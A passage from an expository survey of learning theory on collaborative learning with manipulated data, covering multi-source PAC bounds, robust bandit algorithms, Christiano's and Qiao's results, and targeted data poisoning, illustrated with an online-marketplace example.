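As well as a proportion, a marketplace may want a rule that uses the price, the distance and the merchant's age to predict whether an order will be late. In PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, the goal is to find, with high probability, a rule whose error is close to that of the best rule in some class.

When the records don't show who sent them and an adversary can corrupt a fraction β of them, no learner can get its error below 2β with a probability above one half, however many records it has, even if a perfect rule exists. This is a 2002 result by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, cited in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020).

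Konstantinov and colleagues showed that learning becomes possible again if the system knows which records share a source and fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. For many common classes of rules, the error above that of the best rule is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)Nk}} \;+\; \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{k}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. As in the estimation problem, only the sampling error shrinks as users join.

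Suppose, for example, that new merchants account for 5% of honest users' purchases and always deliver on time. Manipulators run 5% of the accounts and fill every record with a late delivery from a new merchant. If the senders' names are removed, 4.75% of all records truthfully praise new merchants and 5% falsely condemn them, so the system learns that new merchants deliver late. If the names are attached and each user has 100 records (k = 100), the manipulators stand out, because each has 100 purchases from new merchants while a typical honest user has about five. But if k = 1, each manipulator has one such purchase and so does one in twenty honest users, so the names don't help.

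Learning also depends on keeping each account's records separate, not only on confining the adversary to certain accounts. Konstantinov and colleagues showed that if the learner merges all the records before it starts, the same confined adversary can force an error above β/(8(1 − β)) with a probability of more than 1/20, however large k and N are.

Their own learner keeps each source's records separate and compares the sources in pairs. It finds the rule whose error rates on the two sources differ most, and uses that difference as the distance between them. It accepts a source if it is close to at least half of the others. Honest sources pass because they are a majority and resemble one another. A false source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source, so training on it does little harm. The learner then trains on the records from all the accepted sources together.

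Pooling is therefore worthwhile for honest users despite the manipulators. A user who learns alone from k records has an error of order 1/√k. With many users, pooling reduces the error to about β/√k, which is a tenth as large when β = 10%, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

It is less clear how much better a learner could do. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that an error of order β/k is unavoidable no matter how many sources there are, but this is well below the β/√k their learner achieves. They also ignored computing time, and comparing two sources on every possible rule can be very slow. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) gives efficient algorithms for simpler rules that classify a quantity by the interval it falls in.

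### When honest users differ

All these guarantees assume that honest users' records come from the same or similar distributions. Let ω be the largest total variation distance between any honest user's distribution and the target distribution the system is meant to learn. Qiao and Valiant's lower bound then becomes ω + β/(2√(2k)). Neither more users nor more interactions reduce ω, because every honest user may differ from the target in the same direction. At β = 1% and k = 100, manipulators account for less than 0.1 percentage points of unavoidable error, so if honest users can differ from the target by 5 points, those differences may be the much bigger problem.

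Differences between honest users can let manipulators go undetected, even if those differences cancel out on average. A manipulator can imitate an honest user who is ω away from the average, and no number of interactions will distinguish the two. If all the manipulators do this in the same direction, they shift the estimate by about βω.

With larger differences, a filter may remove honest users. Suppose the merchant is late with 10% of orders in cities and 40% in the countryside, where 15% of customers live. With 100 orders each, city customers report about 10 late deliveries and rural ones about 40. To the filter, the rural customers look like a coordinated minority. If it removes them, the estimate is right for the cities and 30 points off for the countryside. If it keeps them, manipulators can pose as rural customers. More interactions separate the two groups more clearly but don't show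 whether the smaller one is honest. (Learning a separate rule for each user is a different problem, with limits of its own.)

The theorems also assume that each honest user's k records are independent. If a snowstorm delays all the orders someone placed in one week, those orders together carry little more information than a single order. In the extreme case where a user's orders either all arrive late or all arrive on time, k = 100 is no better than k = 1.

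This assumption fails in a recommender even without an outside event such as a snowstorm, because what users buy depends on what the system has already learned from them and from the manipulators. For systems that learn as they go, Christiano's bound of roughly √(kβ) per user allows an extra loss of order √(β/k) per decision. When β = 1% and k = 100, this is ten times as large as β/√k.

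## What changes when the system sees only the result of what it chose?

Under partial feedback, the system sees only how the option it chose turned out. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. *Online Decision Problems with Large Strategy Sets* (Kleinberg, 2005) describes a gambler in front of a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs, who learns about a machine only by playing it. The original motivation came from medicine, where an experimenter sees how a patient does on one treatment and has to decide what to give the next patient.

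A bandit algorithm must sometimes try options that look poor, because it can't otherwise find out whether they are. A single user makes too few choices to do much of this. With 20 purchases, a customer can try at most 2% of 1,000 merchants. A million such customers could together try every merchant 20,000 times, so pooling their experience should help even more here than under full feedback. But pooling only works if one customer's experience with a merchant helps predict another's.

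### Estimating results that nobody saw

A system usually handles missing results by recording a loss of 0 for every option it didn't choose and dividing the loss it observed by the probability of choosing that option. If it picks a merchant with probability 1/1,000 and the customer reports a loss of 0.5, it records 500. This estimate is right on average, since 500 × 1/1,000 = 0.5. But it is 0 in about 999 of every 1,000 rounds and 500 in the remaining one, so the system needs many more rounds to average out the noise.

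In Christiano's algorithm for partial feedback, the noise multiplies one term of the bound by S, the number of options the system chooses between in a round. The regret of the honest group H is at most of order

$$\eta S T + \frac{\ln M + R(H)}{\eta}$$

where η is the learning rate and R(H) is the cost of working out which users belong to H. With the best choice of η, this becomes √(ST(ln M + R(H))). If the operator has a rough idea of the manipulator share β, the cost R(H) can be as low as N·h(β), where

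$$h(\beta) = \beta \ln\frac{1}{\beta} + (1-\beta)\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

which is about 0.056 at β = 1%. For a million users, ln M is negligible beside this. The regret per decision is then about √(S·h(β)/k), ignoring constants, which is √S times what a comparable algorithm achieves with full feedback.

S is the number of options in a round, not the number of strategies for choosing between them. If each search brings up five merchants and 1,000 strategies disagree about which to recommend, S is at most 5, and at β = 1% the regret falls to 0.1 per decision after about 28 purchases per user. If each of the 1,000 strategies instead always recommends its own merchant, S = 1,000 and reaching the same regret takes about 5,600 purchases per user.

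### A perfect option that the system never finds

Christiano proves that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on S. In the proof, each of N users makes S/2 decisions among S options. For any algorithm, the losses can be set so that, afterwards, one can identify a large group of users and a single option that had zero loss for all of them in every round, although the system gave them a loss about half the time.

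The losses follow three rules:

1. For every pair of a user and an option, flip a fair coin that shows 0 or 1.
2. The first time the system gives the user that option, the loss is whatever the coin shows.
3. Every later time it gives the same user the same option, the loss is 1.

The dissertation's third rule has a 0 that should evidently be a 1. With 0, any option would become perfect for a user after one try, so the system could repeat its first choice forever and no user would lose more than 1 in total. The proof also takes the expected loss on a repeated option to be 1 two sentences later. With the 0 corrected to 1, the argument works as follows.

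The system's expected loss is at least 1/2 in every round. If it picks an option that is new to the user, it has no information about the coin, and if it picks an old one, the loss is certain. With 1,000 options and 500 decisions, each user's expected total loss is therefore at least 250, and only about three users in a million would lose less than 200.

Each user has tried at most half of the options, so the average option has reached at most half of the users. There must therefore be an option a* that at least half of the users never tried. The coins for a* and these users have not affected anything so far, and about half of them show 0. The users whose coins show 0, roughly a quarter of everyone, form the group H. They never tried a*, so its loss for them was 0 in every round.

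It remains to rule out that H consists of unusually lucky users, since the system may have had some reason not to give them a*. But nearly everyone lost close to S/4, so a group as large as a quarter of all users can't be made up of exceptions. (The printed proof has S/2 at this point, which is another slip and doesn't affect the conclusion.)

In a marketplace with a million users and 1,000 merchants, then, 500 purchases per user are not enough. About 250,000 customers have a bad experience in about 250 of their 500 purchases, even though one merchant had a perfect record for all of them. Pooling users' reports doesn't help, because one user's coins carry no information about another's. This can happen without anyone lying, since the 750,000 users outside H report truthfully but have different experiences.

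Christiano concludes that there are essentially no robust collaborative algorithms for the plain bandit problem, since a user who learns alone also needs a number of decisions of order S. That seems right for a guarantee that must cover every possible group, but the construction is harsher than it first looks, because if the customers in H had actually gone to a* every time, the third rule would have spoiled it from the second visit on. Regret compares the system with the losses as they stood in each round, so a bound on regret fails here, even though no policy of actually sending customers to a* would have saved them.

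H also contains only a quarter of the users, which corresponds to β = 75%. For a small β, the same construction does much less damage. Suppose a new option is bad with probability 0.5% instead of 50%, and users make five decisions each. H can then include about 99% of users, but the system loses only about 0.005 per decision. At β = 1%, the upper bound above guarantees no protection until k passes about 56. These two results bound the harm a 1% minority can do with 1,000 options, but they don't determine it.

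### When honest users share every expected result

The members of H in that construction agree about only one option. Much better bounds are possible if they agree about every option. In *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005) studied a community in which a constant fraction of users are honest and fall into coalitions. Members of the same coalition who try the same product at the same time can expect the same quality. The quality may change over time, different coalitions may have different tastes, and dishonest users may do anything.

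Awerbuch and Kleinberg gave an algorithm for this model that reduces the average regret per honest user to any small constant in polylogarithmic time, meaning that the number of rounds grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Earlier methods converge in linear time, according to the abstract of a talk on *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, so a marketplace ten times the size would need ten times as many rounds with those methods, but only slightly more with a polylogarithmic one.

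When one member of a coalition makes a bad purchase, the others can now avoid making the same one. The group can therefore divide the options among its members, but they still have to learn whom to believe.

It is harder to say whether 20 purchases would be enough. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, the square of that logarithm is about 190, and its cube is about 2,600. "Polylogarithmic" covers all of these, so the result describes how the requirement grows but not how many purchases a particular marketplace would need.

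Christiano objects that the shared-quality assumption is strong and likely to fail if some merchants behave adversarially. A merchant who serves first-time buyers well and cheats regulars breaks it, because two customers who buy on the same day get different treatment. So does a merchant who gives good service only to people with a large following. Christiano's own algorithm does not make the assumption, so its bounds for the plain bandit problem are weaker.

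### Learning whom to block

*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) makes the stricter assumption that each option has the same probability of success for every user in every round. Under this assumption, the paper derives explicit formulas, and users hardly need to communicate.

There are n honest users, m manipulators and S options, and the best option beats the second best by a gap g. Each honest user chooses from a short list of options, where some places are permanent and two can change. The user picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks the more often the user tries it. From time to time, the user asks a randomly chosen account to recommend an option. Honest accounts name the one they have used most often lately. The recommendation replaces the weaker of the two changeable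 options.

A user who learns alone has to test every option. Telling a bad option from the best one takes on the order of (ln k)/g² tries, and each try adds g to the regret, so the total regret is of order S(ln k)/g. If everyone is honest, each user only has to test a small share of the options and wait for the best one to spread by recommendation, which cuts the regret to order (S/n)(ln k)/g.

Vial and colleagues proved that a single manipulator can eliminate this gain. Users of the earlier algorithm trust every recommendation, so the manipulator can recommend a different bad option each time until they have tested them all. Their regret then returns to order S(ln k)/g, as if they had never communicated.

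The proposed remedy is for users to block accounts that give bad advice. If a recommendation from round t turns out badly, the user ignores that account until round t². An account that makes a bad recommendation in round 10 is blocked until round 100. A second bad recommendation in round 100 blocks it until round 10,000, and a third in round 10,000 blocks it until round 100 million. Over a million rounds, it can therefore make only three bad recommendations to that user. Honest accounts also make mistakes early on, before they have much data, but early blocks are short, so the best option can still spread.

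With blocking, the regret of each honest user is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\,m+\frac{S}{n},\; S\right\}\frac{\ln k}{g}$$

The term m arises because each manipulator can make each honest user go through roughly one full test of a bad option. Earlier tests add less to the total because ln t doubles each time t is squared, so the last test accounts for about half of it.

With S = 1,000 options, 100 honest users and 10 manipulators, the factor in front falls from 1,000 to 20. If g = 0.1, someone who always used the second-best option would lose 0.1 per round. Ignoring constants, the bound on total loss falls below that person's total after about 20,000 rounds, compared with about 1.4 million for a user who learns alone. Both are far more rounds than any shopper will complete, though a machine that chooses which advertisement to show could complete 20,000 in a day.

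The bound depends on the number of manipulators, not their share. In the marketplace with a million users, a 1% share is 10,000 accounts. This exceeds the 1,000 options, so the formula gives no benefit from pooling. At a fixed β, extra users eventually make the guarantee worse, because they bring more manipulators and each honest user has to find out separately whom to block. In a small community, pooling can still help even when manipulators outnumber honest users. For example, with 5 honest users, 50 manipulators and 1,000 options, the factor is 250.

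The result holds for any behaviour by the manipulators, including collusion and a long record of good advice followed by bad. This is an advantage over trust scores that manipulators can game by reviewing honestly for a few months. The result is this strong because the model favours honest users. Manipulators can only make suggestions, while honest users judge every option by their own results, which nobody can falsify.

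### Combining estimates on a central server

If a central server collects everyone's estimates and averages them robustly, the bound depends on the share of manipulators rather than their number. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) analysed this for linear bandits, in which d features, such as price, distance and delivery time, describe each option. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown but the same for all users and options, so trying one option also gives information about the others.

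Fewer than half of the accounts are manipulators. The system works in phases:

1. The server decides how often users should try each remaining option, so that the trials give as much information as possible about the weights.
2. The users divide the trials among themselves, and each sends back an estimate of the weights. Manipulators may send anything.
3. The server computes an estimate of each option's reward that a minority of false reports can't move far.
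4. It puts a margin of error around each estimate, wide enough to cover both chance and the manipulators.
5. It drops the options that are clearly worse than the best one and starts again with the rest.

Over k rounds, the regret of each honest user is at most of order

$$\left(\beta+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)\sqrt{dk}$$

up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(dk) for a user who learns alone. With 100 users, 5 of them manipulators, 10 features and 1,000 rounds, this comes to about 0.015 per decision instead of 0.1. More users shrink the term 1/√N but leave β alone, so at β = 5% collaboration can never cut the regret by more than a factor of about 20.

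Mitra and colleagues also proved that a regret of order β√k is unavoidable. Their upper and lower bounds, which they describe as matching, depend on β and k in the same way, but the manipulators' term in the upper bound is larger by a factor of √d. Per decision, the limit is of order β/√k, the same as for batch estimates that users send in once. So partial feedback does not by itself make manipulation worse, provided that everyone faces the same environment.

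Confining the corruption to certain accounts makes a large difference. Mitra and colleagues contrast their model with one in which an attacker can alter the reward in any round with a fixed probability. An earlier lower bound for that model shows that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the loss per decision never shrinks to zero. When some accounts are entirely honest, the server gets clean information in every round, even though it can't tell which accounts sent it.

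The analysis requires k to be at least Nd. With 10 features, that means 1,000 rounds per user for 100 users, but ten million rounds per user for a million users, so the theorem doesn't cover the marketplace. It suits a few hundred machines that act all day, such as the robots the paper gives as an example. Variants of the algorithm handle features that change from round to round, with the same bound, and rewards that are a non-linear function of the weighted sum, with a slightly weaker bound.

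| Source | What honest users have in common | Extra loss per honest user | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One good strategy | √(S·h(β)·k) | Few options per decision, or k well above S·h(β) |
| Awerbuch and Kleinberg | Expected quality of every option at any moment | A small constant per decision, after polylogarithmic time | A constant fraction of users are honest |
| Vial and colleagues | Fixed success rates | min{m + S/n, S}·(ln k)/g | Fewer manipulators than options |
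| Mitra and colleagues | Fixed weights on d features | (β + 1/√N)·√(dk) | β below 1/2 and k at least Nd |

Later work also considers users who are selfish but not hostile. In a bandit problem, a user can benefit by letting others try the doubtful options and then copying the best one, but if everybody does this, nobody explores. *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior* proposes protocols that penalise such free-riding. It proves that when users communicate only once, no Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no user gains by changing their own behaviour alone) involves free-riding. In the experiments, a free-rider had lower regret than the other users but incurred larger penalties. Such penalties work on people who care about their results within the system, but a merchant who pays for false reviews earns the money elsewhere and may accept the penalty as a business expense.

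### Accept-or-decline decisions

So far the system has looked for one good option or strategy. A customer who comes across a particular merchant only has to decide whether to buy from them. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, called collaborative filtering. In each round a user and a merchant meet, and the system either accepts or declines on the user's behalf. If it declines, the loss is 0 and the system learns nothing. If it accepts, it sees a loss between −1 (an excellent purchase) and 1 (a terrible one).

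The benchmark also changes, to the total loss that the honest group H would have had by buying only from the best set of merchants, chosen in hindsight. This is much more demanding than a benchmark of the single best merchant, because it requires a correct answer about every merchant that H meets.

A low total of reported losses would still not protect honest users, so Christiano's algorithm learns about changes to its current policy. A typical change would have one group of users buy only from certain merchants and everyone else carry on as before.

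For each meeting, the algorithm assigns a probability to each of many such changes. Let J be the total probability of the changes that set the decision for this user and merchant to "accept", and let C be the total for those that set it to "decline". The rest leave the current decision as it is. The algorithm accepts with probability J/(J + C). For example, if J = 0.3 and C = 0.1, it accepts with probability 0.75. Applying the changes to that policy gives an acceptance probability of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75, which is still 0.75, so on average they have no effect.

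This protects the honest users. The changes the algorithm is considering don't alter its results, so they can't improve them. But the underlying learning method has low regret, so it would have found any fixed change that brought a large improvement, which means no such change exists. In particular, having H buy only from its best merchants would have improved the results very little. That change leaves all other users' decisions as they were, so the manipulators' reports about their own purchases make no difference.

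The bound comes from a trade-off over how often to experiment. The algorithm only learns about a merchant when it accepts, so it accepts with a probability of at least η even when it expects a bad result. Over T rounds, these experiments cost at most about ηT. Dividing the observed losses by a probability that may be as small as η makes them noisy, and the algorithm compensates with a very low learning rate, η². The noise then adds another term of order ηT, while the cost of learning the right group is of order N/η². Here N counts merchants as well as users. The total is of order

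$$\eta T + \frac{N}{\eta^2}$$

The two terms are equal when η = (N/T)^(1/3), which gives a regret of order T^(2/3)N^(1/3). If there are far fewer merchants than users, T/N is close to k, and the regret per decision is of order 1/k^(1/3). The manipulator share β doesn't appear in this bound, so the guarantee is no better with one manipulator than with many.

Christiano also shows that no algorithm can get below order √(NT). In his proof a single user meets N merchants, T/N times each, and every purchase has a loss of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Any policy has an expected total loss of 0. But some merchants will by chance have a good record, and someone who had bought only from those would have gained about 0.4√(NT). (The printed theorem has the sign for payoffs, although the proof uses losses.)

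The proof is about merchants, but a similar argument works for users. If N users each meet one such merchant k times, we can afterwards divide them into the lucky, who should always have accepted, and the unlucky, who should always have declined. The regrets of the two groups add up to about 0.4√(NT) on average, so at least one group has at least half of that. Per decision, this is of order 1/√k. As with the missed merchant a*, the group can be defined only in hindsight, and manipulators do not cause its regret.

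Ignoring constants, the two bounds translate into the following numbers of decisions per user when H includes a large share of the users:

| Target regret per decision | Enough for Christiano's algorithm | Minimum for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The gap between the columns seems to be due to computation, not a lack of information. The system could treat every possible set of merchants as a strategy and use the bandit algorithm from the start of this section, with S = 2 because it can only accept or decline. Its regret would be at most of order √(NT), in line with the lower bound, and this bound improves as β falls. With a million users, 10,000 merchants and β = 1%, reaching a regret of 0.1 per decision would take only about 13 decisions per user, again ignoring constants. The minimum of 100 doesn't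 contradict this, because it comes from groups of about half the users. But the system would have to keep track of 2^10,000 strategies, which no computer can do.

The algorithm behind the larger numbers avoids this by using a table of probabilities for pairs of accounts. But it has to solve a large optimisation problem before every decision, and the time this takes grows faster than the square of the number of users. For a million users, that is more than a trillion steps per recommendation. Christiano lists as open problems finding a version fast enough to use and finding one that learns more efficiently from partial feedback. He knows of no statistical obstacle to the second.

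## Can any single honest user be guaranteed good outputs?

Given enough decisions, a system can guarantee that no honest user does much worse than they would have by learning alone, but it can't guarantee that each of them benefits from pooling data with others. Bounds on the total loss of honest users apply after far fewer decisions, but only because they don't specify how that loss is divided among the users.

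### Where the losses can fall

Suppose that manipulators hold 5% of the marketplace's million accounts and that each user makes 20 purchases. The group bound that Christiano proves, of order √(kβ) per user, is then about 1 (taking the constant in the bound as 1). The total over all users is about a million, so the bound would still hold even if 50,000 honest users got the worst possible merchant every time.

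In general, the bound allows the system to fail up to N√(β/k) users on every decision:

| Purchases per user, k | Bound on average regret per user | Users the system could fail every time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 7,100 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 2,200 |

When each user makes more purchases, there are fewer such users, but each of them has more bad purchases. The bound guarantees that there are none only when k, the number of purchases per user, exceeds βN², or 50 billion.

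A loose bound doesn't show that this happens, but manipulators have a reason to try. Suppose two strategies differ only in how they treat rural addresses, and 50,000 honest customers live in the countryside. If all 50,000 manipulators claim rural addresses, they send half of the reports on which the strategies differ, which is above the threshold for simple pooling at any quality gap below 1. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) gives the example of speech recognition, where a model that is right on 99.9% of the data may still fail badly for 0.1% of users, such as people with an unusual accent.

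Christiano's bounds hold for every subset of users, including the 50,000 victims, but the version that gives √(kβ) guarantees the victims nothing. Its bound on the total regret of a group of n users is of order √(T(N − n)), which grows with the number of users outside the group. For the victims this is 4.4 million, although they can't lose more than a million between them. With 20 purchases per user, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for any group of fewer than 200,000.

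### Impostors with unusual needs

Qiao studied what it takes to satisfy every honest user. In his model, one correct rule applies to everyone, but each user meets a different mix of cases. The system asks accounts for labelled examples, chooses which to ask next, and then gives each account its own rule. It succeeds if, with at least 90% probability, every honest user gets a rule that is wrong on less than 10% of that user's own cases.

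The system needs a separate prediction rule for each user. Suppose only two customers ever buy from a certain merchant, and one reports that every order is late while the other reports that every order is on time. One of them is lying. If the system must give both the same prediction, it can't guarantee the honest one better than chance accuracy, however much data it collects. With separate rules, it can base each customer's predictions on that customer's own reports, so a lie affects only the liar's predictions.

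Qiao measures overhead, the total number of examples the system needs divided by the number it would need for one user alone. Learning separately for N users has an overhead of N. Blum and colleagues showed in 2017 that the overhead can be as low as order ln N if everyone is honest. Qiao proved that with manipulators it can be kept to order βN + ln N, and that no algorithm can avoid the βN term in the worst case.

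The proof that βN is unavoidable uses impostors. In the marketplace, it goes like this:

1. Almost all honest customers buy only from ordinary merchants, so their reports reveal nothing about specialist ones.
2. One honest customer makes 40% of their purchases from 100 specialist merchants, and uses them all equally often. Some of the specialists are reliable and some aren't, and knowing about one gives no information about another.
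3. Each manipulator invents a list of reliable specialists, then reports exactly as a customer with the same habits would if that list were true.
4. The true list is as likely as any of the invented ones, so the system can't distinguish the honest customer from the impostors.
5. The system therefore has to learn from each of these accounts separately, as if each were the honest one.

To get the honest customer's error below 10%, the system needs to know about roughly half of the specialists, since it can guess correctly about half of the others. It takes about 170 purchases to come across that many. With 50,000 impostors, the system needs about 8.5 million purchases in total to serve this one person. (The printed proof has a share of 20% in place of 40%. With that share, guessing alone would bring the error down to about 10%, so the argument needs the larger figure.)

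The honest customer would need to make 170 purchases even without manipulators, because no other honest customer has relevant experience. The manipulators only increase the number of accounts that need this many purchases. Collecting this much data from each account is expensive for a company that pays for each labelled recording, but much less so for a marketplace where people shop anyway. Even there, the unusual customer still has to learn from their own purchases alone.

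Most customers are less unusual, and Qiao's algorithm lets them share:

1. Take all the accounts that don't yet have a rule, and find a rule that agrees with every example from at least 90% of them.
2. Test this rule on fresh examples from each account. If it makes few enough errors, the account keeps it and leaves the process.
3. Repeat until manipulators could make up more than a tenth of the remaining accounts.
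4. Learn separately for each account that is left.

At least half of the accounts leave in each round. A shared rule may be wrong for some people, but the test catches this, because it uses each account's own examples. Testing a rule also takes far fewer examples than learning one. For a million accounts and 100 specialist merchants, the formulas give about 160 examples for a test and about 2,300 for learning alone, ignoring constants. (The 2,300 is a guarantee for any problem of this size, so it exceeds the 170 in the example above.)

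At β = 1%, fewer than 100,000 of the million accounts remain for the last step. If β exceeds 10%, the algorithm doesn't pool.

The overhead of βN + ln N holds only if some rule in the class is perfectly correct and honest users never mislabel an example. The number of users also can't be much larger than the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible combination. The VC dimension is 100 in the specialist example. With many more users, testing every account becomes the main source of overhead.

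The algorithm is also far too slow for a large system, because step 1 searches through all groups that contain 90% of the accounts. Qiao conjectures that no fast algorithm can do much better than learning separately for everyone, unless there are very few manipulators. The evidence is that finding a large group of accounts that agree is at least as hard as finding a large clique in a graph (a set of points all connected to one another), a famously difficult problem. This suggests that Qiao's method can't be made fast, but a different method might work.

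### A group of one

The table shows what Christiano's bounds for sequential learning give a single user over 20 purchases, with 1,000 strategies, a million accounts, full feedback and all constants taken as 1:

| Method | Bound on one user's regret |
|---|---|
| Learning alone | 12 |
| Dissertation, algorithm behind the √(kβ) bound | 4.5 million |
| Dissertation, algorithm set for groups of one | 21 |
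| 2016 algorithm | At least 7,500 |

Since nobody can lose more than 20, all of the collaborative bounds are empty. (The earlier figure of 23.5 for learning alone includes a factor of 2.)

The 4.5 million arises because 999,999 users are outside the group. The dissertation has another algorithm, which starts with a fixed probability that any given user belongs to the group. If the operator sets this probability to 1/N, the regret of a single user is of order

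$$\sqrt{k\,(\ln M+\ln N+1)}$$

compared with √(k ln M) for learning alone. The extra ln N is the price of considering every user as a possible group of one. For the same regret per decision, a user needs about three times as many purchases as they would alone. The setting is also bad for the honest majority, whose bound rises to about 17 each.

Christiano's 2016 algorithm adapts to the size of the group by trying many learning rates and many guesses at the honest share, and learning which work best. This adds to the regret a term of order √(T ln ln T), which the paper leaves out of its main bound because it usually makes little difference. For 20 million rounds the term is about 7,500. Spread over 950,000 honest users, that is less than 0.01 each, but the bound allows all of it to fall on one person. For any group of fewer than about 380 users, this term alone exceeds the group's largest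 possible loss, so the bound guarantees them nothing. A single user would have to make about 3.4 million purchases before the term fell below their largest possible loss.

The main bound in the 2016 paper has a second problem for small groups. Christiano derives it from a more detailed theorem, using an inequality that fails when the group is less than about a fifth of all users. When the group is 1% of users, for example, the side of the inequality that should be smaller is about nine times larger. The detailed theorem contains a term for the differences between the system's losses and the best strategy's losses in other people's rounds. For a group of one, this term can reach √T, or about 4,500. Christiano claims in the abstract that adding users, even hostile ones, never significantly degrades performance. The bounds support this claim for large groups but not for one person.

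How many like-minded users does someone need before pooling helps? If the operator sets the dissertation's algorithm for groups of n users, and n is a small part of N, each member's regret is of order

$$\sqrt{k\left(\ln\frac{N}{n}+1+\frac{\ln M}{n}\right)}$$

With 1,000 strategies and a million accounts, this is lower than the bound for learning alone once the group has more than about 2,700 members. In the 2016 paper, Christiano explains why smaller groups struggle. Suppose the users form many clusters of equal size, each with its own tastes, and a new user already knows which strategy suits each cluster. The new user still has to find out which cluster is theirs, and choosing among 1,000 clusters is as hard as choosing among 1,000 strategies.

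### Letting each user fall back on their own record

A simple method protects every user individually without working out who is honest. The following calculation uses standard bounds and assumes full feedback, but it is not a published result.

Give each user two advisers. One is the pooled system, which learns from everybody's reports. The other is a solo learner, which applies multiplicative weights to that user's results alone. A third learner, which also sees only this user's results, decides which adviser to follow in each round. It has just two options, so its regret against the better adviser is of order √(k ln 2). The regret per decision falls to ε after about

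$$k=\frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

decisions. For ε = 0.05 this is 277, with constants taken as 1, or about 1,100 with the factor of 2 from the earlier derivation. Someone who listens to 20 songs a day would make 277 decisions in two weeks, but someone who makes 20 purchases would never get there.

This formula doesn't depend on how many manipulators there are or what they do. Manipulators can corrupt the pooled advice, but they can't change what the user experiences, and the third learner's bound holds for any sequence of losses. For example, manipulators might let the pool give someone excellent advice for months and then make it give bad advice. Over 277 decisions, that person still loses at most about 14 more than they would have by following the better adviser throughout.

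However, the better adviser may not be very good. With 1,000 strategies, a solo learner takes about 2,800 decisions to come within 0.05 of the best one. If the pool's advice is bad for a user, that user therefore does roughly as well as they would learning alone, with the same slow start.

The fallback also has a cost for users whom the pool serves well, because they sometimes follow the solo learner when they shouldn't. Over 20 purchases this can add 3.7 to each user's loss, compared with about 1 from the group bound at β = 5%. The operator can reduce this cost by giving the pool more weight at the start. A lemma in Christiano's 2016 paper allows each option to have its own starting weight and learning rate. The regret against an option with a starting weight of w is then of order √(k ln(1/w)), which leads to the following trade-off:

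| Starting weight of the solo learner | Extra loss over 20 purchases if the pool is good | Decisions until a user is within 0.05 of learning alone if the pool is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 277 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 921 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1,198 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 1,842 |

With a weight of 5%, the protection harms a well-served user about as much as the manipulators do under the group bound. Badly served users then wait about four times as long as they would with equal weights.

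The calculation no longer holds under partial feedback. While a user follows the pool, the solo learner gets no information about the merchants it would have chosen, so it may still perform poorly when the user needs it. It may be a weak fallback anyway, because learning alone is so slow under partial feedback.

### When the attacker picks the victim first

The fallback works because the victim makes many decisions and can notice that the pool's advice is bad. But an attacker may care about only one decision by one person. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes a business or political group that plants fake likes, shares and comments on a social network so that certain users see its content. The group has no interest in disturbing anyone else's feed.

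This is called instance-targeted poisoning, and the model has four steps:

1. The system collects n records, and the victim's case comes from the same population.
2. The attacker sees all the records, the victim's case and its correct answer.
3. The attacker rewrites up to a fraction β of the records.
4. The system learns from the altered records and makes a prediction for the victim.

Here β is a share of records, not accounts. The system doesn't know which records came from the same person, so this is effectively the case k = 1.

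If some rule in the class is perfectly correct, the lowest error a system can guarantee is of order dβ, where d is the VC dimension. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, 2022) proves this and shows that a deterministic learner, which always gives the same answer for the same data, can achieve this error.

The factor d arises because the attacker can concentrate on one case. Suppose 100 small merchants each receive just under 0.1% of all orders, and the attacker can rewrite 0.1% of the records. An attacker who doesn't know which merchant the victim will use can erase the evidence about only one of them, which affects about one order in a thousand. An attacker who does know can erase the evidence about that merchant. The victim's order goes to one of the 100 merchants about 10% of the time, and the system then has to guess. Rewriting 0.1% of the records therefore produces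 an overall error of about 5%.

The situation is worse in the agnostic setting, where even the best rule makes mistakes. Suppose a merchant is late with half of its orders, and the system predicts the majority outcome in its million records. Even without an attack, no method could be right more than half the time. The number of late orders has a standard deviation of 500, so an attacker who rewrites 1,000 records (0.1%) can shift the count by two standard deviations, which is enough to make the prediction wrong about 98% of the time.

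Other deterministic learners have the same weakness. Any useful one predicts "late" for a merchant who is usually late and "on time" for one who rarely is. Somewhere between these two cases, changing a few records changes the prediction. Hanneke proved that for any deterministic learner, some attack raises the error to at least twice that of the best rule. Chornomaz and colleagues describe the same result as an error close to 1, which matches Hanneke's bound when the best rule is wrong about half the time. A deterministic learner can still be useful if the best rule is nearly perfect, because Hanneke found one whose error is at most a constant times the best rule's, plus a term of order dβ.

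Randomness removes most of the attacker's advantage. In the example with late orders, the system could draw 1,000 of the million records at random and follow their majority. On average, the attacker has altered only one of them. That record changes the outcome only if the vote is almost tied, which happens a few percent of the time. The attacker can therefore raise the error from 50% to perhaps 53%, rather than to 98%.

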